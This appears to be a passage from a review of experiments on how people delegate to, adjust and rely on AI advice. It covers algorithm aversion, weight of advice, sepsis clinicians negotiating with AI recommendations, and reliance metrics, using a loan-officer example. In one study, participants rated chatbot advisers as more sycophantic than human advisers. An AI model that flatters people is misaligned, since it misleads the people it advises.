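The paper suggests that people value choice because the things they pick for themselves usually suit them better, and because acting for themselves teaches them what works. A random task with no feedback offered neither benefit. If this explanation is right, participants were following a habit that makes more sense outside the laboratory. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2023) found substantial differences in how much people in a large online sample value autonomy of choice, so an average premium may describe few of them.

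### Being allowed to change the answer

Giving people evidence about an algorithm does not always reduce their doubts. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people were less willing to use a statistical forecasting algorithm after seeing it perform, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. A loan officer who reads the AI's full record, including the 5% of cases it got wrong, might become less willing to use it.

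In three studies in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), people chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm, and their pay depended on the result. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm when they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. The preference held even when the experimenters severely restricted the changes.

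*Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* suggests that people keep control because they want to have some effect on the result. Doubt alone does not explain well why they want even a small adjustment, because someone who thinks a forecast is badly wrong gains little from the right to move it slightly. These experiments used simple forecasting algorithms, so people might judge today's AI systems differently.

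In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) tested the right to override in a market. Their 300 participants played sellers in pairs. In each period, each seller set a price from 0 to 5, and the one with the lower price sold to all 60 simulated customers, who would pay no more than 4. Sellers with the same price split the customers. One hundred participants always set their own prices, another hundred could outsource pricing to an algorithm for a whole game, and the last hundred could take the algorithm's recommendations and override them in any period. Everyone played five games, and each game had a 95% chance of continuing after every period.

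The algorithm had learned to keep prices high. It charged 4 as long as the other seller did. If the other seller undercut that price, the algorithm charged 1 until both had charged 1 in the same period, then went back to 4. Participants with access to the algorithm saw how much it had earned in an earlier experiment, and everyone played practice games against it.

On average, 53% of sellers used the algorithm when they had to outsource completely, and 82% did when they could override it. Both groups had the same information, so doubt about the algorithm's quality cannot by itself explain the difference. The difference doesn't measure the control premium either, because sellers who could override the algorithm weren't committed to its recommendations, and anyone might reasonably prefer a non-binding option to a binding one.

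The table shows a seller's average profit per period, in the experiment's currency, depending on what both sellers chose.

| Seller's choice | Other seller uses the algorithm | Other seller does not |
|---|---|---|
| Outsource completely | 120 | 57 |
| Decline to outsource | 95 | 50 |
| Take overridable recommendations | 69 | 61 |
| Decline recommendations | 61 | 70 |

Sellers earned 120 each when both outsourced, the most two sellers can earn by cooperating, but only 69 when both took recommendations, because they kept overriding them. Sellers who took recommendations followed one to charge 4 between 50% and 79% of the time, depending on the game. After someone had undercut, they also often ignored the recommendation to charge 1, which delayed the return to high prices. By the last game, customers paid lower prices in both groups with access to the algorithm than in the group without it.

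The two sets of experiments can be reconciled. Normann and colleagues point out that in the 2018 forecasting studies, too, people's changes made the algorithm's forecasts less accurate. Those people still did better overall, because the algorithm's forecasts, even made slightly worse, were more accurate than the ones they would otherwise have used. In the pricing game, by contrast, one seller's change could set off many periods of low prices for both sellers.

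Refusing to outsource could also be a sensible response to experience. The table shows that outsourcing paid better on average whatever the other seller did, but some sellers exploited the algorithm by undercutting it, charging 1 to make it cooperate again, and then undercutting it once more. Sellers who had outsourced and met this tactic earned 21 per period, compared with 90 for those who had outsourced and faced a human who did not use it. In the first game, 59% of the sellers who outsourced against a human earned less than the average for two humans. Someone with that experience has a reason to take back control that has nothing to do with disliking algorithms. (The tactic also earned less than cooperating would have, so those who used it may have cared more about beating the other seller than about money.)

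### An adviser that people preferred to a delegate

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three roles for the same language model. In groups of three, 243 people traded coloured chips worth different amounts to different players. Everyone played three games. In one, an Advisor recommended an offer or a response, which the player could edit. In another, a Coach commented on the player's planned move. In the third, a Delegate acted for the player, who could read its reasoning but not veto its decision. Players could also ignore the AI on any turn.

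When Zhu and colleagues asked people which AI role they would want if they played again, 44% chose the Advisor, 19% the Delegate and 15% the Coach, while 21% wanted no AI.

Groups gained most when they had access to the Delegate. In an earlier experiment without AI, groups achieved 53.7% of the greatest possible gain from trading. Access to the Delegate raised this by 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the Coach and 0.6 for the Advisor. The evidence for the Delegate's advantage is weak, however, because the p-value rose from 0.033 to 0.10 after a correction for testing three roles, and the comparison relies on groups from a different experiment.

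Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter", meaning that people ignored the AI's proposals or made them more cautious. Players changed 29% of the offers they had asked the Advisor to write, and they made the trade smaller more often than larger. Only 30.5% changed their offer after hearing from the Coach.

The results of the trades don't fit this explanation very well. If editing had caused most of the loss, AI-assisted offers should have produced much less value in Advisor games than in Delegate games. But accepted AI-assisted offers produced almost as much per trade in Advisor games (3.20) as in Delegate games (3.29), and there were about as many of them. The difference was larger for offers that people made without AI, which produced 2.68 per trade in Advisor games and 3.11 in Delegate games. Zhu and colleagues think the Delegate's offers improved everyone's bargaining.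 They also suggest that stronger players may have chosen to play by hand when the only alternative was the Delegate. Time pressure could also have contributed, because the AI took about ten seconds of a 60-second turn to respond, which left people less time to consider its advice.

It is also unclear whether individuals lost anything by keeping control. Access to the Delegate was associated with an increase of about 0.028 in a player's own score, from a baseline of 0.179, but this could be due to chance. Within Delegate games, players who never let the AI make an offer scored slightly higher than those who did (0.218 against 0.201). The question about future games had no money attached, so nobody can calculate a control premium from the 44% who chose the Advisor.

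Their comments suggest that control mattered. One person wrote, "I also like that I still have full control." For those who wanted no AI, doubt about the AI is a more plausible explanation than overconfidence. They had the least confidence in their own ability before the game, at 3.63 out of 5 compared with 4.00 or more in the other groups. The instructions deliberately left out how well the AI performed, and people who trusted AI more at the start used it more. Zhu and colleagues favour algorithm aversion as the simplest explanation, but players who had never seen the AI's record had good reason to be unsure of it. Showing some players that record before they chose would help to distinguish aversion from reasonable doubt.

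### Trusting the AI and still wanting to check

If doubt were the only reason for keeping control, people who trusted an AI would hand over the whole task. For *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) asked 56 people at a university in Milan about trust and delegation. Each person watched seven short videos of everyday activities and answered a question about the order of events in each. They then saw an answer they believed came from an AI, rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4, and said how they would use it to summarise a similar video.

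People chose to use the AI and verify its output in 58.7% of the 392 trials, to reject it in 29.1% and to delegate fully in 12.2%. When a person's trust was one point above their own average, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times higher. But even in the 217 trials with a trust rating of 3 or 4, people kept control 79.3% of the time.

That figure includes 26 trials in which people rejected the AI. Excluding those trials, people wanted to verify the AI's output in 76% of high-trust trials. They also chose full delegation much less often when they rated their trust 3 (12% of trials) than when they rated it 4 (42%). Many people who gave a 3 may have thought that the AI was good but still wrong often enough to be worth checking, in which case they lost nothing by keeping control.

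The choices were hypothetical, so nobody had to do the checking they said they would do, and nobody faced consequences for delegating to an AI that was wrong. The sample consisted mostly of engineering students, who may be more used to checking AI output than other people. Chiatti and colleagues propose recording what people hand over, inspect and take back during real tasks, but have not yet done so.

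Wheeler and colleagues surveyed a broader group of US adults and found a similar reluctance to hand over everything. Participants asked for the AI to do an entire task in only 15% of responses. This share ranged from 10% for mental health and emotional support to 25% for communication.

Wheeler and colleagues also asked people how much they worried that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling. Those who worried more wanted less automation, even after the analysis accounted for their trust in the AI. This is some evidence that people keep tasks because they value doing them. But worry had a much smaller effect than trust. On five-point scales, one extra point of trust went with 0.47 points more desired automation, and one extra point of worry with 0.08 points less.

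### Answering for delegated work

None of these experiments varied who would be blamed for a mistake. The most relevant recent evidence on accountability is a survey by Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) in *When AI works, employees worry*. They argue that an employee who delegates a task to AI hands over the work but remains responsible for it, and so keeps thinking about the task after hours. They call this state AI process vigilance.

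Their questionnaire divides it into four parts, with three questions on each. Progress monitoring is keeping track of the delegated work. Output quality concern is worry about whether the result will be good enough. Error anticipation is expecting mistakes that will need correcting later, and loss of control is the feeling that one no longer controls the work. A loan officer at dinner might wonder whether the AI has finished the day's files, whether its letters make sense, which approval will lead to a complaint, and whether there is still a way to stop it.

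Zhang and colleagues surveyed 642 employees who worked at least partly from home and used AI for work every week. The employees first reported how much they depended on AI to do their tasks, and seven weeks later they answered the questions about vigilance. Those who depended more on AI were more vigilant, with a correlation of 0.553. More vigilant employees also dwelt on work more in their free time and felt less recovered from it.

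If delegation does cause this worry, the working hours it saves overstate how much effort it saves. An employee might sensibly keep an hour-long task if handing it over would mean worrying about it all evening.

The survey cannot show that delegation causes the worry. Zhang and colleagues measured vigilance only once, seven weeks after asking about dependence, so we can't tell whether it had risen since then or which came first. People who are conscientious or have demanding jobs may both use more AI and worry more about their work, and people who tend to agree with questionnaire statements will score higher on both scales. Zhang and colleagues explain the correlation by accountability, but the survey did not test this explanation because it had no separate measure of blame or responsibility. A better test would be to promise some employees that they won't have to answer for the AI's mistakes,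 and then see whether they worry less and delegate more.

The data's close fit to the statistical model is another reason for caution. The model assumes that seven underlying traits, such as dependence and vigilance, produce the correlations among answers to the 39 questions. Chi-square measures how far the actual correlations depart from those the model predicts. If the model were exactly true, chi-square would on average equal 681, the model's degrees of freedom. Zhang and colleagues report 683.76. Two other measures of fit, for which perfect scores are 1 and 0, were 1.000 and 0.003.

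Real questionnaires seldom fit this well. Two questions with similar wording usually correlate a little more than the underlying traits predict, and with 642 people, a chi-square test detects many such small departures. Data simulated from the model would typically fit this closely. Real answers can too, so the close fit does not show that anything is wrong with them, but other researchers should repeat the survey before anyone relies on the exact figures. Even a perfect fit would not show whether dependence causes vigilance, because the same correlations can arise in other ways.

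### When keeping control is rational

People often have better reasons for keeping control than the feeling it gives them, though the word "premium" suggests that they are paying for that feeling. An experimenter who measures only money or accuracy will miss these reasons.

Blame can lead people to keep control even when the AI is more accurate. Suppose the AI is wrong on 4% of loans and a loan officer on 6%. The bank takes $100 from the officer's bonus for each error the officer let through unread, but only $50 for an honest misjudgment. Delegating then costs the officer an average of $4 per loan and deciding costs $3, so the officer is better off deciding, although the bank gets two more errors per hundred loans. The bank could solve this by making the penalties equal. Blame can also lead people to give up control. If managers ask hard questions only when someone overrules the AI and turns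 out to be wrong, officers will follow its recommendations even when they know better.

Zhu and colleagues also point out that when a professional negotiator's AI agent makes a damaging deal, it may be unclear whether the blame belongs to the person who delegated, the algorithm or its developers. A negotiator who expects to take the blame has good reason to read each offer first. The cautious trades that people preferred in the chip game might also build goodwill between parties who will meet again, but players could not benefit from that in a single session of nine turns.

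Neither argument explains the results with the geometric shapes, where participants had nobody to answer to and no relationship to protect. They also had no useful private information, because the right answers were random. At work, people often know things the AI does not. An officer may have heard that the town's largest employer is about to close, or may know that an applicant's income was low last year because of parental leave.

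Suppose the officer has private information about one loan in ten. On those loans, the officer is right 95% of the time and the AI 80%. On the rest, the AI is right 96% of the time and the officer 90%. Delegating everything gives 94.4% correct decisions. If the officer decides only the loans they have private information about, accuracy rises to 95.9%, so some control is worth keeping even though the AI is better on average. If the officer also decides a quarter of the ordinary loans, accuracy falls to about 94.6%, which removes nearly all of the benefit.

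## How people question and partly accept a recommendation

So far the loan officer has either followed the AI's recommendation on a loan or overruled it. People often accept a recommendation only in part, and they do so in four main ways.

If the recommendation is a number, a loan officer can move part of the way towards it. An officer who planned to lend $100,000 might lend $112,000 after the AI recommends $140,000. A record that lists only acceptances and rejections would show this as a rejection, even though the applicant gets $12,000 more because of the AI.

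If the recommendation has several components, the officer can adopt only some of them, such as the AI's interest rate but not its five-year term. The officer can also accept on a condition, for example by approving the loan if the applicant's employer confirms the salary. Whether the officer follows the AI then depends on the employer's reply. If the AI has drafted a letter, the officer can edit it before pressing "send". The bank's software may count this as acceptance whether the officer changed one comma or rewrote all the reasons.

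### Moving part of the way towards a number

Weight of advice is the fraction of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that their final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

For the officer who moved from $100,000 to $112,000, the measure is 12/40 = 0.30. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it fully gives 1.

The measure is undefined when the person and the AI agree from the start, and erratic when they nearly agree. If the first estimate is 138 and the advice is 140, a final answer of 142 gives a weight of 2. People also sometimes move away from the advice, and researchers usually count this as 0. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) point out in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* that this makes advice look more influential than it is.

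An average weight can also hide differences between individuals. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats an older warning that an average may come from a mixture of strategies. If seven officers ignore the AI and three copy it, the average weight is 0.3, although no officer moved 30% of the way toward the AI's recommendation.

Estimates of how much people rely on advice also depend on the measure. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) fitted a statistical model to people's forecasts and estimated the weight they put on a personal AI's advice at 0.55. Weight of advice was 0.41, calculated after dropping small disagreements and limiting every value to between 0 and 1.

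### How much weight advice deserves

Suppose the officer's estimates of what applicants can afford are too high as often as they are too low, with a standard deviation of $20,000. The AI's errors are also unbiased, with a standard deviation of $10,000, and are unrelated to the officer's. If the officer puts weight w on the AI and 1 − w on their own estimate, the variance of the final error, in thousands of dollars squared, is:

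variance = (1 − w)² × 20² + w² × 10²

The variance is lowest when w = 20² / (20² + 10²) = 0.8, where it equals 16 + 64 = 80. The standard deviation is then about 8.9, below the AI's 10, because the two errors sometimes point in opposite directions and partly cancel.

With a weight of 0.3 on the AI's estimate, the standard deviation falls from 20 to 14.3, but the officer would have done better by copying the AI. To beat the AI alone, the officer has to give it a weight between 0.6 and 1. An equal split gives 11.2, which is still worse than copying the AI. Equal splits work well between advisers of similar ability, but they beat copying the better adviser only if the other's errors are less than about 1.7 times as large.

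The officer's and the AI's errors are often correlated, for instance because both read the same inflated payslip. A correlation of ρ adds 2w(1 − w) × ρ × 20 × 10 to the variance. The table shows the standard deviation of the final error in thousands of dollars.

| Weight on the AI | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.25 | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.3 | 14.3 | 15.0 | 15.7 |
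| 0.5 | 11.2 | 12.2 | 13.2 |
| 0.8 | 8.9 | 9.8 | 10.6 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

At a correlation of 0.25, the best weight rises to about 0.88 and the error falls only to 9.7. At 0.5, the best weight is 1, so the officer's own estimate adds nothing.

An officer who overlooks the correlation between the AI's information and their own will treat the AI's agreement as independent confirmation and become too confident. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) include this mistake, called correlation neglect, in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, a model of people who imperfectly combine their own information with an AI's. A working paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) had already found correlation neglect in radiologists, who also gave the AI's information too little weight.

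### Evidence that people discount advice

Bailey and colleagues combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of advice of 0.39, meaning that people moved 39% of the way from their first estimate towards the advice. They moved 32% of the way when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Studies with low weights may be missing from the literature, so the true average could be lower. The literature search ended before today's chatbots existed.

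An average weight of 0.39 does not by itself show that people underweight advice. The usual benchmark of 0.5 assumes that the adviser is as accurate as the person. If the adviser's errors were independent of the person's and 25% larger, the best weight would be almost exactly 0.39.

In a stronger test, *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) worked out the best response to each piece of advice. Their 89 participants watched moving dots for half a second, marked the direction they thought the dots were moving, and rated their confidence. They then saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence and gave a final answer. Each person worked with seven advisers, most modelled on that person's earlier performance. One was 20% more accurate than the participant, and another matched the participant's accuracy and confidence.

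A Bayesian model calculated the best final answer from everything the participant could have known at that point. People adjusted to the different advisers but gave too much weight to their own judgments and confidence, and this hurt them most with the better advisers. In a second experiment, Zonca and colleagues told participants how accurate both they and the adviser were, but the errors persisted. Publishing the AI's record might therefore help a loan officer less than the bank hopes, although judging dots for half a second is very different from reading a loan file.

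*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes two common explanations for why people discount advice. They may stay too close to their first estimate, or they may know their own reasons but not the adviser's. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people underreacted to AI predictions more because they overrated their own information than because they doubted the AI. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people judged whether someone in a photo was over 21. The weight they gave the AI was about 0.03 lower for every ten points of extra confidence in their own judgment and about 0.03 higher for every ten points of accuracy they attributed to the AI, though these are only correlations.

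People can also give an algorithm the right weight on average but the wrong weight in individual cases. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* uses the term naïve advice weighting for giving an algorithm the same weight whether or not one has useful information that it lacks. Suppose the officer's standard deviation falls from 20 to 5 for applicants whose employer the officer knows well. The best weight on the AI is then 0.2 for these applicants and 0.8 for everyone else. An officer who always uses 0.5 has an error of 5.6 for applicants with a familiar employer, compared with 5 if the officer ignored the AI. For everyone else, the error is 11.2 instead of the 8.9 that the best weight would give.

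### Whether people discount algorithms more than humans

Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were averse to algorithms they had seen err. But Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people moved further towards the same kind of advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Both results can be true if people favour an algorithm at first but quickly abandon it when it errs.

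Later reviews give a more complicated picture. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes a meta-analysis of 163 studies that tested whether people prefer AI when they consider it more capable than humans and don't think the task needs a personal touch. The American Marketing Association's summary *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* reports a strong preference for human advice when people have to decide whether to follow it. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) argue in *Not all AI is created equal* that resistance to AI depends heavily on context, is changing fast, and often results from how researchers study it. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) combined 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion and found a modest overall effect of 0.23.

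Experts may accept an algorithm's advice in only one direction. In *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion*, an AI's advice to invest had no significant effect on investment experts, who believed that a sound case for investing required tacit knowledge the AI lacked. In response, they examined the investment more closely and often reached a different conclusion. They did not treat human advice this way.

Recent comparisons suggest that a general preference for AI or human advice may matter little. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, the fitted weight was 0.55 for both a personal AI and a human expert. It was 0.65 for an AI described as belonging to the enterprise, but the estimates were too uncertain to distinguish the three. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a donation with a chatbot or another person,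 or gave them no advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also as more sycophantic. Donation decisions did not differ between the three groups, though individuals may have changed their minds in opposite directions, which a comparison of groups would miss.

### Adopting part of a portfolio

Weight of advice needs adjusting somewhat when a recommendation contains many numbers. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 employed South Koreans to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven investment products, with a bonus that depended on simulated returns. Each person then saw one of two AI-generated portfolios, chosen at random, and could revise their own. One portfolio was aggressive, with 30% in a very risky product, and the other was more cautious.

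Choi and colleagues placed every portfolio on a scale where the cautious recommendation was 0 and the aggressive one was 1. People who saw the aggressive recommendation chose portfolios that averaged 0.37 higher than those chosen by people who saw the cautious one. The researchers call this share of the difference between the recommendations, about 37%, pass-through. Because people were randomly assigned a recommendation, the advice must have caused the difference in their choices.

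Responses varied a good deal around the average. Nineteen percent of people changed nothing. Nearly all the others moved towards the AI's portfolio, typically about halfway, and many also made changes the AI had not suggested. Some people resisted the advice because of a mistaken belief. Twenty-seven percent of participants believed their first portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's, but this was true for only 3%. Those who believed this revised their portfolios as much as other people did, but less in the AI's direction.

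The recommendations came from GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which are now old. Newer models might give better advice, but participants knew only that an AI had made the portfolio, so their behaviour may not depend much on which model made it.

### How intensive care clinicians negotiated with an AI

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, studied partial acceptance by listening to 24 intensive care clinicians as they decided how to treat patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The main choices were how much intravenous fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Doctors often disagree about both, and nobody can be sure afterwards which choice was right.

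Each clinician thought aloud while considering four cases based on real patients. They decided the first case without AI. In the second, they saw a written recommendation from a model that had learned from past patients. In the third, the recommendation came with a chart of the measurements that had mattered most, and in the fourth, it came with a ranking of five possible treatments. For each type of treatment, the clinicians recorded only whether they would increase it, reduce it or leave it unchanged.

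Their choices fully matched the AI's about 42% of the time when they saw its recommendation and 33% when they did not. Judging from that small difference, one might conclude that they mostly disregarded it. What they said while deciding suggested four patterns:

| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision without the AI's influence |
| Negotiate | 12 | Followed, adjusted, rejected or delayed separate parts of the recommendation |
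| Consider | 3 | Took the whole recommendation or none of it, depending on the case |
| Rely | 2 | Accepted at least part of the recommendation every time |

The twelve negotiators made 36 decisions with the AI, and it had no influence on half of them. In 14 decisions, they agreed with its recommendation on either fluids or vasopressors but not both. In 12, they considered the recommended dose and usually rejected it. Others agreed with the plan but changed its timing. One would have given fluids first and added the vasopressor a couple of hours later if the patient did not respond. The form had no place for doses or timing, so these responses appear only in the recordings.

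Clinicians questioned the recommendations for several reasons. Some thought the doses were absurd. One said of 75 millilitres over four hours, "To me that's like sprinkling water on her." The objection was reasonable, because the small doses resulted from how the model grouped past treatments. Eleven wanted bedside information the AI did not have, such as an ultrasound or the effect of raising the patient's legs. Some could not see why a measurement on the explanatory chart supported the treatment. Eight expected the AI to follow the standard guideline of giving fluids before vasopressors. That objection is harder to assess, because a system that only repeated the guidelines would add little.

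Reading the AI's recommendations sometimes made the clinicians who ignored them doubt a decision they went on to make anyway. The negotiators rated the AI's usefulness at 4.6 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.8 for everyone else.

Sivaraman and colleagues also noticed that clinicians often made decisions that differed from both the senior doctors' majority choice and the AI's recommendation. Of the 36 decisions that differed from the majority choice, only six fully matched the AI's. This is weaker evidence of compromise than it seems, because the AI agreed with the majority on two of the four patients, so any decision that differed from the majority on those patients also differed from the AI.

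The study shows that clinicians can negotiate with an AI, but not how common this is. All 24 clinicians worked in one academic hospital system, and the researchers deliberately chose cases where the AI disagreed with what most doctors had done in the past. They sorted the clinicians into the four patterns afterwards, based on three decisions each. The cases had no known right answers, so the researchers could not tell whether negotiation led to better treatment.

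### Whether partial acceptance improves decisions

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) examined that last point in a larger experiment, reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. They gave 228 US physicians four to six difficult sepsis cases each. For every case, five specialists had already rated 14 to 16 possible plans without seeing the AI's output. Some plans were conditional, such as giving some fluid and adding a vasopressor if there was no response.

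Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose one of the top-rated plans in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 47.1% for physicians without AI, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.077). If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have chosen a top-rated plan in only 31.8% of decisions. The physicians therefore avoided most of the harm from weak advice, but it is unclear whether the advice helped them.

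They seem to have avoided it partly by adjusting bad recommendations, which Sivaraman and colleagues call "advice adaptation". When the advice was poor, 38.8% of physicians with AI chose a plan one step away from it, such as the same fluids with one vasopressor instead of none, compared with 25.5% of physicians without AI. Neighbouring plans were top-rated far more often than plans further away. When the advice was good, the share choosing a neighbouring plan fell from 48.7% without AI to 21.3% with it.

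However, physicians did not always tell good advice from bad. Those with AI advice chose exactly the recommended plan about 19 percentage points more often than those without it, and this increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. The study also had only six cases, so any comparison of good and poor advice involves only a few patients.

Other recent studies also find partial acceptance in medicine. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), clinicians adjusted AI treatment plans to fit their own style of practice, often because the plans were more aggressive than their usual treatment. Such adjustments may correct a bad plan or may equally preserve a clinician's bad habit.

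In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians reviewed AI recommendations and used what they found useful. The share of their plans that followed clinical guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. The quality rating went up in 51 of 200 scenarios and down in six. Physicians had mostly lost marks by leaving things out, so a list of suggestions would help as long as they could recognise the good ones.

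Doctors may be less free to accept only part of a recommendation in a real hospital. Doctors in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) wanted clear recommendations that they could ignore, but worried about legal trouble if the patient's record showed that they had disagreed with the AI. A doctor with that worry might accept a whole plan despite doubting half of it.

### Agreeing with an adviser's decision or its reasons

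People can also agree with an adviser's recommendation but reject the reasons for it, or the reverse. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* separated these two judgments in an experiment with 121 people. Each participant first filled in a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work.

Three AI advisers answered each dilemma. For someone who valued caring for others above achievement, one adviser recommended going to the party because being there shows care, and another recommended going because it would strengthen the person's reputation. The third recommended staying at home because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself. Participants chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision.

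Participants chose an adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision in 40% of cases. They chose the one that matched both their values and their decision in 31%, and the one that matched only their decision in 29%. This doesn't show that people care more about reasons than decisions, because when two advisers recommended the decision a participant favoured, sharing the participant's reasons made no detectable difference. People seem to have liked hearing a case for the other option in terms they could accept.

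The experiment inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire instead of asking what they would do. Some advisers counted as disagreeing with participants may therefore have recommended what those participants wanted.

Participants then considered the same advisers for new tasks, without seeing what the advisers would say. They no longer clearly preferred any adviser. The one that had argued for the opposite decision, which they had preferred before, lost about 13 percentage points relative to the one that had matched both their decision and their values.

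The preference had already disappeared when people chose an adviser only to consult, and it did not shift further towards the fully matching adviser when they chose one to act for them. The results therefore don't support delegation very well as the explanation, even though a person can ignore a contrary opinion but may not be able to undo a contrary action. The change may have come from having to choose an adviser without reading its answer.

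Delegation had a clearer effect on whether people wanted an AI at all. People turned down all three advisers in 12% of choices about consulting an AI, 27% about having it draft something and 38% about letting it act on their behalf. The figures for consulting and acting are the most comparable because they cover the same six tasks. People with stronger values were more likely to refuse to consult an AI or have it draft something, but not clearly more likely to refuse to let it act for them. All of these choices were hypothetical.

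### Who controls a heavily edited draft

Suppose the bank's AI drafts a memo about a self-employed baker who wants a loan. The draft focuses on the baker's unstable income and recommends declining. The officer corrects two figures, rewrites nine of the ten sentences, softens the tone, and declines the loan. Another draft based on the same facts could have focused on the baker's record of repaying every loan for eight years.

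The officer rewrote nine of the memo's ten sentences and could have changed the tenth, but the sentence they kept may have determined what the other nine were about. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier research showing that AI suggestions can influence what people write and the opinions they express, even when those people have the final say.

The bank could test this by measuring pass-through, as Choi and colleagues did for pensions. It could give 100 officers the draft about unstable income and another 100 the draft about repayment, which recommends approving, and let them all edit freely. If 70 officers in the first group declined the loan and 40 in the second did, the choice of draft would have changed the outcome in about 30 cases out of 100, however thoroughly the officers rewrote the text. To separate the effect of the framing from that of the recommendation, the bank would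 have to repeat the test with drafts that differed only in framing.

That would show how much the drafts influenced the group, but not who controlled the decision about this particular baker. Control depends on whether the officer treated the framing as something to decide. An officer who thought about the repayment record and concluded that unstable income mattered more controlled the decision and accepted one part of the draft. Another officer may have fixed every sentence without noticing that the case could be seen differently. That officer had just as much power over the memo but never used it on the framing, which decided the outcome.

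The two finished memos could be identical, so the bank could learn more by asking officers to write down the main consideration before they open the AI's draft. An officer who had already written "unstable income" did not get the idea from the AI.

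## Measuring reliance from people's decisions

Reliance is easier to measure when a decision has only two possible answers, because a person can't partly accept the advice. In a judge-advisor experiment, researchers then only have to check whether the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer were right. Suppose the bank does this for 100 loans that an officer must approve or decline, and that it somehow knows the right decision for each.

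| Before the officer sees the advice | Loans | Officer then switches | Officer finally right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer and AI both right | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Only the AI right | 30 | 18 | 18 |
| Only the officer right | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Neither right | 10 | 0 | 0 |

If the officer and the AI are both wrong about a yes-or-no question, they have given the same answer. They therefore agree on 60 loans from the start and disagree on 40. The officer's initial decisions are right on 60 loans, and the final decisions are right on 74.

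### The main measures

Most measures of reliance divide the number of these loans in one group by the number in another. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) used several of these measures together in an experiment with logic puzzles. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced two of them, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR).

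| Measure | Formula | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | final decisions that match the AI / all decisions | 82/100 = 82% |
| Switch fraction | switches to the AI's answer / initial disagreements | 22/40 = 55% |
| Overreliance (traditional) | final decisions that follow wrong advice / all wrong advice | 14/20 = 70% |
| Underreliance (traditional) | final decisions that reject right advice / all right advice | 12/80 = 15% |
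| RAIR | switches to right advice / cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right | 18/30 = 60% |
| RSR | right first answers kept / cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong | 6/10 = 60% |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | right final decisions after a disagreement / initial disagreements | 24/40 = 60% |
| Final accuracy | right final decisions / all decisions | 74/100 = 74% |

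The agreement fraction is the easiest to collect, because it doesn't require the person's first answer or the correct answer, but it is also the least informative. The officer agreed with the AI on 60 loans before seeing its advice, so only 22 of the 82 agreements can be due to the advice. The switch fraction leaves out those 60 loans, but it doesn't distinguish the 18 switches that helped from the four that did harm.

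When a task has two possible answers, accuracy after initial disagreement is an average of RAIR and RSR, weighted by the number of cases each covers. The puzzles that He and colleagues used had more than two possible answers, so a person and the AI could disagree and both be wrong. Such cases count towards accuracy after initial disagreement but not towards RAIR or RSR.

RAIR and RSR should be read together. An officer who always switched would have a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and one who never switched would have the reverse. An officer who tossed a coin at every disagreement would get about 50% on both. The two measures add up to about 100% in all three cases because the officer switches equally often whether the AI is right or wrong. The officer in the example switches on 60% of disagreements when the AI is right and 40% when it is wrong. This 20-point gap is a simple measure of how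 well the officer tells correct advice from incorrect advice.

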